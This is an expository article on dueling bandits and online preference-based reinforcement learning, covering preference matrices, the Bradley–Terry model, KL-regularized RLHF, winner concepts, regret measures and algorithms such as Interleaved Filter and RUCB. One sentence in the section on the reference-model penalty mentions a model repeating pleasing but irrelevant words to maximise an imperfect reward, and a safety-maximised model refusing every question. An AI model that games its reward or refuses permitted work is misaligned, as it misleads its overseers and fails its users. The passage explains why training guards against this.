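# Dueling bandits and online preference-based reinforcement learning: from finite state spaces to function approximation

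## Learning from comparisons instead of scores

In a dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly proposes two options and is told which one someone preferred, but never sees a score for either. It has to find good options while proposing few bad ones. Preference-based reinforcement learning extends the problem to sequences of decisions. Its best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training stage in which developers adjust a language model using people's comparisons of its responses. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) traces the theory's rough progression from dueling bandits, to problems with a small number of states, and then to problems so large that the learner has to generalise from the cases it has seen.

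### From scores to duels

In the ordinary multi-armed bandit problem, a learner faces K options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. In each round the learner picks one arm and sees a numerical reward, which is usually noisy. Suppose a news site has three headlines for a story, and 5, 4 and 2 percent of readers would click on them. For every hundred readers who see the 2 percent headline, the site gets on average three fewer clicks than it would with the best one. The learner's regret is the sum of such losses over all rounds. Some regret is unavoidable, because the learner can't find out that a headline is weak without showing it. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes this as a dilemma between exploitation (playing arms that gave high rewards in the past) and exploration (trying arms whose reward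 is still uncertain).

All of this assumes a numerical reward to maximise, which many applications lack. The field takes its name from work on one of them, web search. In *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue and Joachims (2009) wanted a search engine to improve from its users' behaviour. The conventional alternative was to pay assessors to grade documents for relevance, which is expensive and ignores who is searching and why. Clicks cost nothing, but they make poor relevance scores.

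The evidence for that came from an eye-tracking experiment that Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) reported in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*. They asked Cornell students to answer ten questions with Google, recorded where the students looked and what they clicked, and had judges order the same results by relevance. The students looked at the top two results almost equally often but clicked far more on the first. When they clicked exactly one of the two, they chose the more relevant result 19 times out of 20 if it was ranked first, but 2 times out of 7 if it was ranked second. Whether students clicked a result also depended on the results around it. When the experimenters secretly reversed Google's ranking, students clicked on less relevant results than they did otherwise.

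Comparisons are much more reliable. If a user skips the second result and clicks on the third, we can reasonably infer that she preferred the third to the second, whatever she thought of either on its own. Preferences that Joachims and colleagues inferred this way matched a judge's preference in 80.8 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 89.5 percent agreement between two judges. Accuracy did not fall significantly even when the ranking was reversed, though the samples were small (34 students in the main phase and 22 in the phase with manipulated rankings).

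Yue and Joachims compared whole ranking functions instead of single results. Interleaving mixes the results of two rankings into one list, and the user's clicks then indicate which ranking served her better, so each query yields one bit. Their algorithm, Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent, treats a ranking function as a list of d weights. For each query it perturbs the current weights in a random direction, runs a duel between the current and perturbed versions, and moves a small distance in that direction if the perturbed version wins. Otherwise it leaves the weights unchanged. Yue and Joachims proved that the expected regret over T queries grows no faster than T^(3/4), provided that a smooth hidden value function with a single peak governs the users' preferences. The bound on average regret per query therefore shrinks only as T^(−1/4), so making it ten times smaller takes ten thousand times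 as many queries. In tests with simulated users, the algorithm did about as well as a method with access to the exact win probabilities, which suggests that seeing only the winner of each duel need not hurt performance much.

At the same time, Yue, Broder and colleagues worked out the version with a finite list of options in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*. They had in mind quantities with no natural scale, such as the taste of food or the attractiveness of a product. In each round t, the learner picks two options i and j, which may be the same, and observes only a single bit indicating which one won.

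### The preference matrix and the link function

The learner does not know the preference matrix, a table whose entry P(i beats j) is the probability that option i wins a duel against option j. Since one of the two must win, P(i beats j) = 1 − P(j beats i), and the diagonal entries are one half. The learner can estimate P(i beats j) as the fraction of duels between i and j that i has won. The closer the true value is to one half, the more duels it takes to tell which option is better.

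Regret now needs a new definition, because there are no rewards to subtract. Suppose for the moment that some option b is the best. A common choice, which Busa-Fekete and colleagues give, charges a round in which the learner proposes i and j

½ · [P(b beats i) − ½] + ½ · [P(b beats j) − ½].

Regret is zero only if both proposed arms are as good as the best arm, b. A learner that has found b can avoid further regret by comparing b with itself, but it learns nothing from these duels because their outcomes are coin tosses. In an ordinary bandit problem, by contrast, playing the best arm still gives the learner information about that arm.

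A matrix for K options has K(K−1)/2 unknown entries: 4,950 for a hundred options. Most of the theory cuts this down by assuming that each option has a hidden reward r and that only the difference in rewards matters:

P(i beats j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)).

The function σ is the link function. It rises from 0 to 1, equals one half at zero, and satisfies σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), so that the two sides of a duel add up to one. With the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) this is the Bradley–Terry model, which one can also write as

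P(i beats j) = e^r(i) / (e^r(i) + e^r(j)).

A hundred options now need a hundred numbers.

Take three responses A, B and C with rewards 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so A beats B with probability 7.39/10.11 ≈ 0.73 and beats C with probability 7.39/8.39 ≈ 0.88. The full matrix gives the probability that the row beats the column:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
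| B | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

A learner that proposes B and C incurs a regret of (0.23 + 0.38)/2, or about 0.31, in that round. If it proposes A and C instead, its regret is 0.19.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the logistic function from a model of noisy judgment, in which a person perceives each option's reward plus a random error and picks the option with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the Bradley–Terry formula follows exactly. Other error distributions give other link functions. With normally distributed errors of variance 1, an alternative that Yue and colleagues mention, the same three rewards would give A a probability of 0.76 of beating B and 0.92 of beating C.

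Bradley–Terry reduces the number of unknowns, but it cannot represent every set of preferences. Under the model, odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B at 2.72 to 1 and B beats C at 2.72 to 1, A must beat C at 7.39 to 1. If people preferred A to C only three times out of four while the other two entries stayed the same, no three rewards could reproduce the table. Rewards also cannot reproduce preferences that run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. With such preferences, it is no longer obvious what "best" means.

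Even when the model is exactly right, duels don't determine the absolute level of the rewards. Rewards of 102, 101 and 100 produce the same matrix as 2, 1 and 0 because the differences are the same. Inverting the link recovers these differences from the matrix, as in r(A) − r(B) = log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only reward differences are identifiable from pairwise data. The usual remedy is to fix the reward of one reference option by convention, say r(C) = 0, which determines the others. But no number of duels will show whether A is excellent or only the least bad of three bad responses.

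### From single choices to trajectories

In reinforcement learning, a learner makes a sequence of decisions. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes this problem in the standard vocabulary of Markov decision processes. At each step the learner is in a state s and takes an action a. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend on s and a. For example, a delivery robot's state is its place in the building and its action is the direction it drives in, but on a slippery floor it may not arrive where it steered. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. An episode is one run of fixed length H, and a trajectory is the record of that run, (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_H, a_H).

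In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner sees a reward after every step and looks for the policy with the highest expected total. In the preference-based version, someone watches two trajectories of H steps each and picks the better one. The usual model still applies, so a trajectory's reward is the sum of its hidden step rewards, and the link function converts the difference between the two sums into the probability that one trajectory is preferred. The learner therefore gets one bit of feedback on 2H actions. If a robot took a good route but scraped a wall, the label doesn't separate the effect of the route from the effect of the scrape.

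A dueling bandit is the special case with one state and H = 1. A trajectory is a single action, and a policy is a probability distribution over the K options. The contextual dueling bandit lies between this case and the full problem. A new state, the context, arrives at random in each round, and the learner's actions don't affect which context comes next.

### Language models as policies

Most of the theory studies RLHF as a contextual dueling bandit. The prompt x is the context, a response y is the action, and the language model is the policy, where π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes y given x. Two responses to the same prompt form a duel, and an annotator's label is the one-bit outcome. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma" and another named Cyril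 Ramaphosa, adding that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second answer.

Developers could ask for grades instead, and *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) lists absolute ratings and comparisons as the two main kinds of feedback. Comparisons are more common for much the same reason as in web search. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that annotators find it easier to compare two answers than to give each an absolute score.

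In online RLHF the learner collects its comparisons as it goes. The algorithm of Wu and colleagues repeats four steps:

1. A prompt arrives at random.
2. The learner samples one response from its current policy and one from the reference model, the language model from which training started.
3. An annotator says which response is better.
4. The learner refits its estimate of the reward to all labels so far and computes a new policy from it.

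In step 4, the learner refits the reward function by maximum likelihood, choosing the function that gives the observed labels the highest probability. Under Bradley–Terry, this means maximising the sum of log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)). Other online algorithms differ mainly in how they choose the two policies that supply the responses in step 2.

*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) defines both offline and online RLHF. In the offline setting, the learner receives a fixed set of prompts, each with two responses from the reference model and a label, and cannot request more. If the reference model almost never writes a certain kind of answer, the dataset contains almost no information about it, even if such answers are good. An online learner can propose such an answer and get feedback on it, but the answer may be bad. Because of this risk, regret is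 a natural measure for online learning, whereas offline theory usually evaluates only the final policy. Xiong and colleagues also study a hybrid setting, in which the learner starts with a fixed dataset and then collects new labels.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

It might seem that the learner should now simply find the response with the highest estimated reward for each prompt. Xiong and colleagues explain why developers do not want that. A model that maximises a reward for safety tends to refuse every question, and a model that maximises an imperfect reward estimate learns to repeat pleasing but irrelevant words. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref:

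J(π) = expected reward of π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses y sampled from π. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as π favours responses that are improbable under the reference model. The weight β > 0 sets how strongly a given departure from π_ref is penalised. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) points out that computing the penalty requires fresh samples from the model in training, because the average is over that model's responses. It does not require new human labels.

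This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt,

π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes two lines. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log(π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Putting this into the objective turns it, for each prompt, into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, exactly when π = π⋆. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model, starts from the same identity.

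To see how β works, suppose the reference model generates the earlier responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so that the worst response, C, is the most likely.

| β | A (reward 2) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference model | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

At β = 1 the optimal policy still produces B slightly more often than A, although A has the higher reward, because the reference model gives B three times the probability of A. The policy comes close to always giving the best response only when β is small.

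The optimal policy also does not depend on the overall level of the rewards. Adding 100 to all three rewards multiplies every numerator by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by Z(x). The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine the rewards up to this constant, so duels provide all the information about rewards needed to optimize the objective.

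### Why tables are not enough

With three responses, a learner can write down the whole preference matrix and compute Z(x) by hand. A language model builds its response from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Zeng and colleagues give the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 as 128,000 tokens. That allows about 10^511 possible hundred-token responses to each prompt. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list. A learner will almost never see the same pair of long responses twice, so it can't learn preferences by counting wins for each pair. Instead, it needs a function class, a set of candidate reward functions through which a label on one pair also gives information about others. Liu and colleagues describe a simple one, in which the reward is a weighted sum of the features that a language model computes for a prompt and a response. The 7-billion-parameter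 LLaMA model has 4,096 such features, so the learner has that many weights to estimate, regardless of the number of possible responses. The guarantees then also assume that the true reward lies in the class or at least close to it.

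## Which option counts as best, and how mistakes are measured

A learner that sees scores can define the best option as the one with the highest expected score. A learner that sees only duels needs another definition. The choice hardly matters while preferences are consistent, but it matters a great deal once they run in a circle. Take three responses with the following preference matrix (row beats column):

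| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each at least 60 percent of the time. Whichever response the learner settles on, people will usually prefer one of the other two.

### Four definitions of a winner

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option with probability above one half. There can be at most one, and the example has none. Most early work on dueling bandits assumed that one exists, as Suk and Agarwal (2024) note in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*.

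The Copeland score of an option is the number of other options it beats, and a Copeland winner is an option with the highest score. A Copeland winner always exists, but several options may tie. Here A, B and C each beat one other option, so all three are Copeland winners.

The Borda score of an option is its average probability of beating the others. A scores (0.6 + 0.3)/2 = 0.45, B scores (0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 0.60 and C scores (0.7 + 0.2)/2 = 0.45. B is the Borda winner, even though it loses to A. A Borda winner also always exists, and ties are less likely than with Copeland scores because the size of each win counts.

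Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, proposed a fourth concept, the von Neumann winner. It is a random mixture of options that no option beats more than half the time. In the example, the mixture plays A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Its chances of winning are:

- against A, ½ · 0.5 + ⅓ · 0.4 + ⅙ · 0.7 = 0.5
- against B, ½ · 0.6 + ⅓ · 0.5 + ⅙ · 0.2 = 0.5
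- against C, ½ · 0.3 + ⅓ · 0.8 + ⅙ · 0.5 = 0.5

In a three-option circle, each option's weight is proportional to how far the win probability in the duel between the other two is above one half. This margin is 0.3 when B beats C, 0.2 when C beats A and 0.1 when A beats B, so the weights of A, B and C are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. A gets the most weight even though its Borda score is the same as C's.

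Such a mixture exists for every preference matrix. Suppose two players each pick an option, possibly at random, and the player whose option loses the duel gives the other one point. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, there is a number v such that the first player can guarantee an average gain of at least v, and the second can prevent her from averaging more. Both players have the same options and rules, so v must be zero. A strategy that guarantees the first player an average gain of at least zero is a von Neumann winner.

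If a Condorcet winner exists, it is also the only Copeland winner and the only von Neumann winner, but it need not be the Borda winner. Suppose A beats both B and C with probability 0.51, while B beats C with probability 0.99. A is the Condorcet winner, but B is the Borda winner because its Borda score is 0.74 and A's is 0.51.

### How circles arise

Circles can arise even if every individual is consistent. If a third of users rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. However, a single ranking can agree with at most two of those three preferences, so the three probabilities can add up to at most 2 in any population of people with fixed rankings. In the running example they add up to 2.1, so some people must contradict themselves. Wang, Liu and Jin, in *Is RLHF More Difficult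 than Standard RL?*, cite experiments by Tversky from 1969 in which people did have intransitive preferences.

Dudík and colleagues measured how often a Condorcet winner is missing in web search. They took random subsets of the 136 ranking functions supplied with the MSLR dataset and simulated the clicks of users looking for general information on a broad topic. The share of subsets with a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the subsets grew. The exact rate depends on the click model, but the trend should be general because each added option is one more that the winner has to beat.

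### The case for each winner

Few people would object to choosing a Condorcet winner when one exists, but algorithms that look for one can fail when there is none. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) warns that such an algorithm may reach no decision even after many comparisons, which is a serious problem when each comparison of two search engines is a live experiment. According to *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016), it can also fail to identify a Copeland winner, the next best choice.

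Zoghi and colleagues prefer the Copeland winner because it is a simple extension of the Condorcet winner. But a Copeland score counts a win with probability 0.51 the same as one with probability 0.99. Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that a tiny change in a probability near one half can therefore reorder the options. If A beat B with probability 0.51 in the example, all three responses would still tie. At 0.49, B would beat both others and win outright. A learner would need on the order of ten thousand duels between A and B to tell these two cases apart.

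Borda scores are less fragile, and they are easy to estimate. The learner pairs an option with a random opponent and treats a win as a reward of 1, which turns the task into an ordinary bandit problem. Borda scores also make sense when preferences change over time. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, study preferences that may change arbitrarily from round to round. Assuming that one option beats all others in every round would rule out many of the changes this setting is meant to allow, but an option's Borda scores can still be added up over the rounds.

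The main objection to Borda scores is that they depend on which options are on the list. Adding two more copies of A to the list in the running example lowers B's score to (3 · 0.4 + 0.8)/4 = 0.50 and raises C's to (3 · 0.7 + 0.2)/4 = 0.575, so C becomes the Borda winner although nobody's preferences have changed. Copeland scores have the same defect, and a single extra copy of A is enough to make C the sole Copeland winner. This is a serious problem if a language model supplies the list, since it may well write nearly the same response several times. The von Neumann winner is unaffected, because the copies of A split its weight of one half between them.

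Social choice theorists have long known the von Neumann winner as a maximal lottery. Wang and colleagues cite a 2016 proof that no other rule satisfies both of two consistency axioms. The first requires that if two groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they vote together. The second concerns sets of similar options and covers the problem of copies.

The drawback of the von Neumann winner is that it may require choosing options at random. In the example, a website that follows it may show different answers to two visitors with the same query, and one time in six it shows C, which B beats four times out of five. The von Neumann winner may also exclude an option that is strong by other standards. Dudík and colleagues give a matrix of five options in which the fourth is both the Copeland and the Borda winner, but the von Neumann winner is an even mixture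 of the first three. The fourth option beats three of its four rivals but loses to the first option three times out of four, and the mixture beats it slightly more than half the time.

In practice the mixtures tend to be small. Dudík and colleagues sampled more than a million matrices from the search data and found no von Neumann winner that used more than five options. The vast majority used one or three, and over 99.9 percent of the mixtures included at least one Copeland winner. Randomisation is less of a drawback for a language model, which usually samples its responses anyway. Partly for this reason, several Nash methods for training language models aim at the von Neumann winner.

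### Assumptions that rule out circles

Many algorithms avoid the choice between winners by assuming that preferences are consistent. Write Δ(i, j) = P(i beats j) − ½ for the margin by which i beats j. Busa-Fekete and colleagues list the usual assumptions:

- Total order: the options can be put in an order such that Δ(i, j) > 0 whenever i comes before j.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: if i comes before j and j before k, then Δ(i, k) is at least as large as both Δ(i, j) and Δ(j, k).
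- Stochastic triangle inequality: for the same three options, Δ(i, k) ≤ Δ(i, j) + Δ(j, k).

A total order is enough to rule out cycles and guarantee a Condorcet winner. The other two assumptions speed up learning because they let the learner draw conclusions about pairs it has never compared. Under strong stochastic transitivity, if i beats j with probability 0.7, then i beats everything ranked below j with probability at least 0.7. The triangle inequality puts an upper limit on margins. If the best option beats j by a margin of 0.05 and j beats k by 0.02, then the best option beats k by at most 0.07, so the learner loses little by proposing k. A relaxed form of transitivity requires only that γ · Δ(i, k) be at least as large as both Δ(i, j) and Δ(j, k), for some constant γ ≥ 1.

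A hidden reward with a logistic link implies all three assumptions, as long as no two rewards are equal. Larger reward differences give larger margins, which yields the order and strong transitivity. The triangle inequality holds because the logistic curve flattens away from zero, so the margin for two reward differences added together is less than the sum of their separate margins. In the earlier example with rewards 2, 1 and 0, each adjacent pair had a margin of 0.23. The margin between the first and last responses was 0.38, which is more than 0.23, as strong transitivity requires, and less than the sum of 0.46, as the triangle inequality requires. With a hidden reward, the option with the highest reward is the winner under all four definitions.

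Suk and Agarwal study an assumption weaker than a full reward model, the general identifiability condition, under which one option beats each rival by at least as large a margin as any other option does. Strong transitivity implies this condition, but the condition also allows the losing options to beat one another in a cycle. The winner has the highest entry in every column of the preference matrix, so it also has the highest Borda score, and the Condorcet and Borda winners are the same.

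### Strong and weak regret

The regret defined earlier is the average shortfall of the two proposed options, where the shortfall of option i is P(b beats i) − ½ and b is now the Condorcet winner. Busa-Fekete and colleagues also define strong regret, which is the larger of the two shortfalls, and weak regret, which is the smaller. In the example with rewards 2, 1 and 0, a duel between the best and worst responses has shortfalls of 0 and 0.38, so the average regret is 0.19, the strong regret is 0.38 and the weak regret is 0.

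The definitions of weak and strong regret are not entirely settled. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (Wang and Ding, 2026) defines both as either 0 or 1 in each round. Weak regret is 1 only if neither proposed option is the Condorcet winner, and strong regret is 1 unless both are.

Weak regret suits a service that shows a user two answers and lets her keep the better one. Strong or average regret is more appropriate when she has to use both, as when a search engine mixes two rankings into one page. Under weak regret, a learner that has found the winner can keep it in one slot and test rivals in the other without adding regret, so it can keep checking its choice and correct a mistake. Wang and Ding prove that the expected weak regret of their algorithm stays below a fixed multiple of the number of options N, no matter how long it runs. Their bound on strong regret grows as N log T, where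 T is the number of rounds. Both results require a Condorcet winner and a minimum margin between every pair of options, but they allow preference cycles among the other options.

### The price of the Borda winner

With Borda scores b(i), the shortfall of option i is the Borda winner's score minus b(i). Suk and Agarwal connect this to the Condorcet version through a weighted Borda score, which is an option's chance of beating an opponent drawn from a given distribution. With equal weights, this is the ordinary Borda score, except that it also counts an option's duel with itself, which does not change the order. If all the weight is on the Condorcet winner, the shortfall becomes the probability that the Condorcet winner beats i, minus ½. Condorcet regret therefore compares an option only with the Condorcet winner, rather than with the whole list as Borda regret does.

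Judging options against the whole list adds a lot of regret. Suppose A and B each win half of their duels with each other, but A beats a poor option C with probability 0.9 and B beats C with probability 0.8. Duels between A and B don't show which has the higher Borda score, so the learner has to propose C, and every duel between A and C adds 0.275 to the Borda regret. If the goal were a Condorcet-style winner, A and B would be equally good and the learner would not need to propose C once it knew that C was weak.

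By a rough calculation, detecting a difference of Δ between two options takes about 1/Δ² duels. If each duel adds a constant amount of regret, exploration adds about 1/Δ² in total, whereas a learner that never finds the better option incurs regret of ΔT over T rounds. The worst case is where these two amounts are equal, at Δ = T^(−1/3), and the regret is then about T^(2/3). If the learner can explore by comparing the two good options directly, each duel adds only about Δ, so exploration adds about 1/Δ in total and the worst-case regret is about √T.

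Worst-case regret grows faster with the number of rounds when it is measured against the Borda winner than against the Condorcet winner. For K options, T rounds and fixed preferences, Suk and Agarwal give the best achievable worst-case regret as √(KT) for the Condorcet winner and K^(1/3)T^(2/3) for the Borda winner. With ten options and a million rounds, these are about 3,200 and 21,500, ignoring constants. When preferences change arbitrarily, Saha and colleagues proved matching upper and lower bounds of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3) for the Borda winner, up to logarithmic factors.

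Structure in the preferences does not necessarily remove the problem. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) proves a worst-case lower bound of order d^(2/3)T^(2/3) for a model with d unknown parameters, even if preferences never change. However, *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) gives an algorithm whose Borda regret grows only logarithmically in T if preferences are fixed and the winner is clearly ahead, and as T^(2/3) if an adversary chooses the preferences.

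### Choosing among policies

Dudík and colleagues introduced the von Neumann winner for contextual dueling bandits, where the learner chooses among policies. A policy assigns an option to each context, for example a ranking of results to each user and query. The probability that one policy beats another is the probability that its option wins, averaged over random contexts. This gives a preference matrix whose rows and columns are policies, so the same minimax argument shows that some random mixture of policies beats or ties every policy. The number of policies may be very large, which makes a Condorcet winner unlikely, and many may be identical, which distorts Borda and Copeland scores.

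Their simplest algorithm lets two copies of Exp4.P, an existing bandit algorithm, spar with each other:

1. Both copies see the context, and each picks an option.
2. The two options fight a duel.
3. The copy that picked the winner receives a reward of 1 and the other receives −1.
4. Each copy updates its weights on the policies.

Regret here is the average margin by which the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, would have beaten the options the learner proposed. Exp4.P guarantees each copy nearly as much reward as any fixed policy would have earned against the same opponent. Adding the two guarantees cancels the duel outcomes, because one copy's gain is the other's loss. This leaves a regret bound of order √(KT log(|Π|/δ)), where |Π| is the number of policies and δ is the probability that the bound fails. A million policies contribute only a factor of about 14 inside the square root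 when δ is not too small. The bound holds even if the preferences change adversarially.

The algorithm stores a weight for every policy, so its running time and memory use grow with the number of policies. Dudík and colleagues therefore offer two alternatives that first collect duels and then compute an approximate von Neumann winner from them. The alternatives' running time and memory use grow only with the logarithm of the number of policies, but both need a subroutine that finds the policy with the lowest loss on any given set of labelled contexts. Practical classification algorithms only approximate this subroutine.

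### Reward regret and preference regret

If there is a hidden reward, the learner's losses can also be measured in units of reward. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, compare the two measures for policies that produce whole trajectories. They assume that the reward of a trajectory is φ · w, where φ is a known list of features and w is an unknown list of weights. Reward regret averages the differences in expected reward between the best policy and the two proposed ones. Preference regret averages the margins by which the best policy would beat them. If φ and w both have length at most 1 and the link is logistic, then

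reward regret / (2(e + 1)) ≤ preference regret ≤ reward regret / 2.

The constant 2(e + 1) is about 7.4. An algorithm that keeps one kind of regret small therefore keeps the other small as well.

The proof compares the two measures for a single policy. If its expected reward is x below the best, its preference shortfall is (e^x − 1)/(2(e^x + 1)). The numerator is at least x, and for x ≤ 1 the denominator is at most 2(e + 1), which gives the left inequality. (Features and weights of length 1 actually allow x to reach 2, but the inequality still holds there, with a shortfall of 0.38 against a required 0.27.)

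The constant has to grow with the reward range, because a preference shortfall can never exceed one half. Policies that fall short by 10 and by 20 units of reward both lose almost every duel. Repeating the proof for a range R would give a constant of 2(e^R + 1), but this is much larger than necessary. The largest possible ratio of the two shortfalls is R/(σ(R) − ½), which is 4.3 for a range of 1 and 20 for a range of 10, or roughly 2R for large ranges. The exponential dependence on reward range in the theory of language models comes instead from the difficulty of estimating rewards from one-sided duels.

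Pacchiano and colleagues define the probability that one policy beats another by applying the link function to the difference between their expected rewards. If outcomes are random, this is not the probability that a trajectory from one policy beats a trajectory from the other. Suppose a safe policy always earns 1, while a risky one earns 10 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The risky policy has the higher expected reward, 2 against 1, so by their definition it wins with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73. In actual duels it wins with probability only 0.2 · σ(9) + 0.8 · σ(−1) ≈ 0.42, so the policy with the highest expected reward is not the von Neumann winner. Wang and colleagues note that under a reward model the highest-reward policy and the von Neumann winner coincide if transitions are deterministic.

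They also prove that a learner that does not know the link function may not be able to identify the policy with the highest expected reward, even if there are only two candidates for the link. The same happens if the link is flat, as when people always choose the trajectory with the higher reward, however small the difference. The learner can then tell from the labels that the risky policy's prize is better than the safe outcome, but not whether the prize is worth 10 or 2. If it is worth 10, the risky policy earns 2 on average and is the better choice, but if it is worth 2, the policy earns 0.4 and is the worse one.

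## Algorithms for a finite set of options

Most algorithms for K options are designed to find the Condorcet winner b while keeping the average regret low. The gap of option i is Δ_i = P(b beats i) − ½, and a duel between i and j adds (Δ_i + Δ_j)/2 to this regret.

### Interleaved Filter

Yue and colleagues published the first algorithm, Interleaved Filter, together with the problem itself. It works as follows:

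1. The learner picks a champion and duels it against each remaining option in turn.
2. An option that clearly loses to the champion drops out.
3. If an option clearly beats the champion, the champion drops out and that option replaces it.
4. When only one option is left, the learner duels it against itself for the rest of the T rounds.

"Clearly" means that the confidence interval around the observed win rate no longer contains one half. After n duels between b and i, the chance that the weaker option leads is at most e^(−2nΔ_i²), so about log(1/δ)/(2Δ_i²) duels are enough to reduce the error probability to δ. A learner that settles on the wrong option may incur regret in each of the T rounds. Busa-Fekete and colleagues explain that algorithms of this type therefore set δ to 1/T, which keeps the expected regret from such a mistake below 1.

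This is why regret typically scales as log T divided by the gap. With a million rounds and a gap of 0.1, the learner needs about 690 duels, each adding 0.05 to the regret, for a total of about 35. With a gap of 0.01, it needs a hundred times as many duels, but each adds a tenth as much regret, so the total is about 345. Yue and colleagues proved that the expected regret of Interleaved Filter is at most of order K log T/Δ_min, where Δ_min is the smallest gap, and that this is optimal up to a constant factor.

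The guarantee requires a total order and strong stochastic transitivity. Transitivity ensures that b beats a weak champion at least as clearly as any other option does, so a weak champion is soon replaced. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues checked these assumptions on 64 ranking functions for web search in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013). More than 97 percent of random subsets of the functions had a Condorcet winner, whatever their size, but the share with a total order fell rapidly as the subsets grew, because a single cycle rules out a total order.

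Yue and Joachims later developed Beat the Mean, an algorithm that needs only a relaxed form of strong transitivity, with a constant γ. The learner has to know γ in advance, and the regret bound contains γ⁷. In the three search problems that Zoghi and colleagues tested, γ was 4.85 for 16 options, which makes γ⁷ about 63,000, and 47.3 for 64 options, which makes it about 500 billion. The bound is therefore too large to be of much use for these problems.

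### Relative Upper Confidence Bound

An algorithm called SAVAGE already managed with only a Condorcet winner, but it had to know T in advance, as did Interleaved Filter and Beat the Mean. Relative Upper Confidence Bound (RUCB), the algorithm of Zoghi and colleagues, drops this requirement too. For each pair it computes an upper bound on the probability that i beats j,

u(i, j) = (wins of i over j)/n + √(α ln t / n),

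where n is the number of duels between i and j so far, t is the current round and α is a constant above one half. An option's bound against itself is exactly one half. Each round has three steps:

1. An option is a potential champion if its upper bounds against all other options are at least one half. The learner picks one of the potential champions at random.
2. The challenger is the option with the highest upper bound against the champion, which may be the champion itself.
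3. The two duel, and the learner updates the counts.

Take the earlier responses A, B and C, where A beats B with probability 0.73 and C with probability 0.88, and B beats C with probability 0.73. Suppose that after 100 duels A has won 30 of 41 against B and 22 of 25 against C, while B has won 25 of 34 against C. With α = 0.51, the upper bounds in round 101 are (row beats column):

| | A | B | C |
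|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1.19 |
| B | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

C can't be champion because its bound against A is below one half. A and B both can, and suppose B is chosen at random. A has the highest bound against B, 0.97, so it becomes the challenger. A wins the duel, and the round adds about 0.12 to the regret.

In round 102, B has won 11 of its 42 duels against A and its bound has dropped to 0.499, which leaves A as the only potential champion. A's bound against itself is 0.50, higher than B's 0.499 and C's 0.43, so A duels itself and the regret is zero. This continues for a few rounds, but ln t keeps growing while the number of duels between A and B stays the same. B's bound therefore rises above one half again in round 107, and the learner tests B once more. These repeat tests become rarer, and their number grows only as log T.

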